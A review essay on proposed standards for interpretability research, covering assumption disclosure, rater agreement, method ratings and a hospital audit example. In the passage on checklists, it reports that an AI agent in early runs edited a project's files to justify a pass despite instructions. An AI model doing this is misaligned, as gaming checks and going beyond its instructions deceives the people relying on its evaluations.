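- name the strategy that supports any causal claim
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing each one
- test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it
- discuss what would follow if the main assumptions were false

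Written standards could follow the example of econometrics, where economists who estimate a policy's effect usually state the assumptions that let them interpret the estimate as causal. They still argue about those assumptions, but readers know which ones are in dispute. In interpretability, a paper that attributes behaviour to SAE features would have to state its assumption that these features are the model's own units and not one of many possible sets. Lin and Liu point out that later researchers tested this assumption and found that about a third of the features in a large SAE were missing from a smaller one.

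To show that the rule is needed, they examined ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Seven had no test that could have counted against their assumptions, and the other three had only a partial one. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as if it established the causal claim, and three did so in part. The two that clearly distinguished the score from the causal claim were both critiques of existing methods.

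Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and one person classified them, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Some of the judgements are also debatable. Lin and Liu record no such test for *Interpretability in the Wild*, the paper on the indirect-object circuit. But that paper searched for sets of parts whose removal would show that the circuit was incomplete, and reported finding some. This seems close to what Lin and Liu are asking for, though the paper did not present it as a test of an assumption. Lin and Liu also write that Bricken and colleagues studied features in GPT-2, but the model was a small one-layer transformer.

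For a larger audit, two people independently classified 30 papers and again found no section on identification assumptions. But they had only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely mention such a section, so the result is weak evidence that none of the papers has one.

The two people also often disagreed. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer 57% of the time, when chance alone would have produced about 42%. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

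kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was somewhat higher on whether papers treated a score as proof of a causal claim, with a kappa of 0.43. Either 19 or 26 papers did so, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements. They argue that the low agreement supports their proposal because it shows how hard it is to find the assumptions in current papers. The low agreement could equally mean that their categories were unclear or that abstracts contain too little information.

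The case for disclosure does not depend on these counts, though, because readers need to know what assumptions a conclusion requires. The rule's main limit is that researchers can list only assumptions they have noticed. The paper on the indirect-object circuit appeared about a year before Makelov and colleagues described dormant pathways, so a list written at the time might have omitted these pathways. Researchers could also avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal language, which would be an improvement if the evidence shows only an association.

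### Judging methods and inferences

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability should become a way of evaluating models, alongside tests of their outputs. To serve this purpose, it argues, interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some experiment could prove it wrong. The paper calls an interpretation reproducible if it stays the same across repeated analyses and unfamiliar inputs. A predictive claim identifies in advance where the model will fail.

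They illustrate this with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". Suppose every doctor in its training data is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for all of them could represent either "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor", the model is choosing a gender based on profession. Both interpretations fit the training data perfectly, so a researcher has to test the neuron on other sentences, such as ones about a female doctor or a man with a different job.

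None of the four families of methods they rate meets all three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models base their predictions on concepts that experts chose beforehand. In one that assesses knee X-rays, doctors can improve the predictions by correcting concepts the model got wrong.

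Lee and colleagues do not give a procedure for assigning these ratings, and it is hard to rate a whole family of methods at once. A picture of attention weights may not predict anything, but the claim that a network classified a film review as negative because of the word "waste" does make a prediction. Jain and Wallace tested claims of this kind in 2019, so at least some are falsifiable. Probing is the only method rated "yes" for reproducibility, yet probes can reliably extract information that a model never uses. The ratings are more useful as a warning about a method's usual problems than as a way to judge a particular result.

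Hu and colleagues are more concerned with how researchers get from a result to a conclusion. They start from the principle that every result depends on how it was measured, and add five others. Researchers should treat their choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis. They should distinguish information a model contains from information it uses, and showing that a part has an effect from showing that it has a particular job. They should also find out how the parts depend on one another, and which aspects of the explanation stay the same in other conditions or models.

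An experiment on mice shows why it matters how parts depend on one another. While a mouse waits to make a movement, a region in each half of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. When scientists briefly silenced the region in one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the wait ended. Each half can therefore maintain the pattern and restore it in the other. Someone who had silenced only one side might have concluded that the region was unimportant.

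Hu and colleagues say that researchers should apply the principles repeatedly, as results raise new questions, rather than as a fixed checklist. A single study need not address all of them. This makes the principles good advice for planning an experiment, but a reviewer could not use them to pass or fail a paper.

### Is it too early?

Some researchers think the field is too young for standards. Olah and Jermyn, for example, want room to explore without fixed measures of success. Such measures could favour people who refine existing ideas over people who try new ones. While Google DeepMind's team was improving its SAEs' scores, someone with an entirely different method would have had no score to compare with theirs.

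Christopher Potts accepts this danger but replies that benchmarks also help unknown researchers get their work taken seriously, and that they can be cheap to replace. His group made AxBench in a few months on a small budget, and he thinks Anthropic could easily afford to make a new version every week. Replacing benchmarks often would make the field less likely to get stuck on old ideas, but it would also make progress harder to measure over the years.

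Lan and colleagues agree that free exploration suits a new field, but think this one now has enough experience to begin writing standards. They want guidelines to set only minimal requirements, each with a justification, and to remain open to revision. They expect general techniques such as activation patching to last, though particular tools may soon be obsolete. They also argue that even poor early drafts would reveal where researchers disagree, and that waiting could leave a body of research too large and varied to organise.

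This reply is more convincing for rules about reporting than for rankings. Requiring researchers to state which ablation they used does not favour any method. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a modest rule of this kind for automated interpretation. Researchers would repeat an evaluation several times, changing only one thing, such as the random choice of examples, and calculate how consistent the scores are. If the consistency is below 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect, they should not use the scores to argue that one design is better than another. This rule is as easy to follow for a new kind of SAE as for an old one.

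Even a minimal checklist can create false confidence if people treat passing it as proof. Bai and colleagues found that questions with only two possible answers worked badly when the evidence was mixed. In early runs, their agent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. Human researchers may satisfy a checklist more subtly, and Lin and Liu worry that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate. More ambitious lists may be too hard to satisfy in full. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) offers a checklist for research on explaining AI but concedes that perhaps no single paper meets every criterion. It also cites a 2023 analysis in which one in three papers had only anecdotal evidence, so even a short list could improve on current practice.

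Lan and colleagues point to older standards in other fields. In biology, the MIAME standard of 2001 lists the minimum that researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and repeat it. It does not cover whether the conclusion is right. Lin and Liu's rule is similar. In medicine, researchers use the GRADE system to rate how certain the evidence for a conclusion is. A rating system for interpretability claims would be harder to justify, because researchers can rarely compare an explanation with a known answer. Medical researchers can often find out whether patients recovered, and so learn which kinds of study tend to mislead.

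### Relying on an explanation without checking it

Lan and colleagues give an invented example of how a standard might protect a hospital. The hospital wants to use a model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. Researchers have published impressive patching results and concluded that certain parts of the model do the necessary reasoning. The hospital's doctors can't assess this conclusion, so auditors assess it for them.

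The auditors obtain the exact model, data and code. They check that the altered descriptions still read naturally and make the model miss urgent cases, and they reproduce the main results with new prompts. Everything seems in order until they notice that the study measured only the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose that before a patch, the model gives "urgent" and "non-urgent" a probability of 20% each, with the remaining 60% spread over other words. Afterwards each has 35%. The probability of "urgent" has risen by three quarters, but the model is no closer to preferring it. The auditors therefore use the difference between the two raw scores:

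difference = z(urgent) − z(non-urgent)

In this example it is zero both before and after the patch. When the auditors recalculate the study's results in this way, several supposedly important parts have little effect or the opposite effect. They won't accept the study until the researchers repeat it with a better measure. The recalculation shows that the evidence was inadequate, though the parts could still matter.

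The hospital could not have found this mistake by reading the paper, and a reviewer might easily have missed it. With a written standard, auditors would know to look for it, and the hospital could ask every supplier for the same information. A public record could also warn the hospital if somebody later refuted a result that the explanation depends on. But auditors need access to the model, which a supplier may refuse, and the choice of measure can be controversial. In the patching dispute, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues distrusted a measure based on score differences, so a guideline requiring such a measure would have favoured their opponents.

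Regulators have similar difficulties. According to Lan and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately, but official guidance states that the required level is unclear. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was more specific in 2023, when it told lenders that they must say which behaviour led to the decision if they refuse credit because of someone's spending. An interpretability standard could help a regulator ask how a lender identified that behaviour and whether anyone tested the answer by changing the input.

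A regulator or hospital still could not infer from a passed audit that the explanation is correct. A rival explanation might also have passed, and patients elsewhere might describe their symptoms in ways that nobody tested. Lan and colleagues say that passing should only increase confidence in a study. Nobody knows by how much, because nobody has yet tracked audited claims to see how many hold up. Until someone does, the hospital has good reason to also test the model's decisions on its own past patients, since that test does not depend on the explanation.
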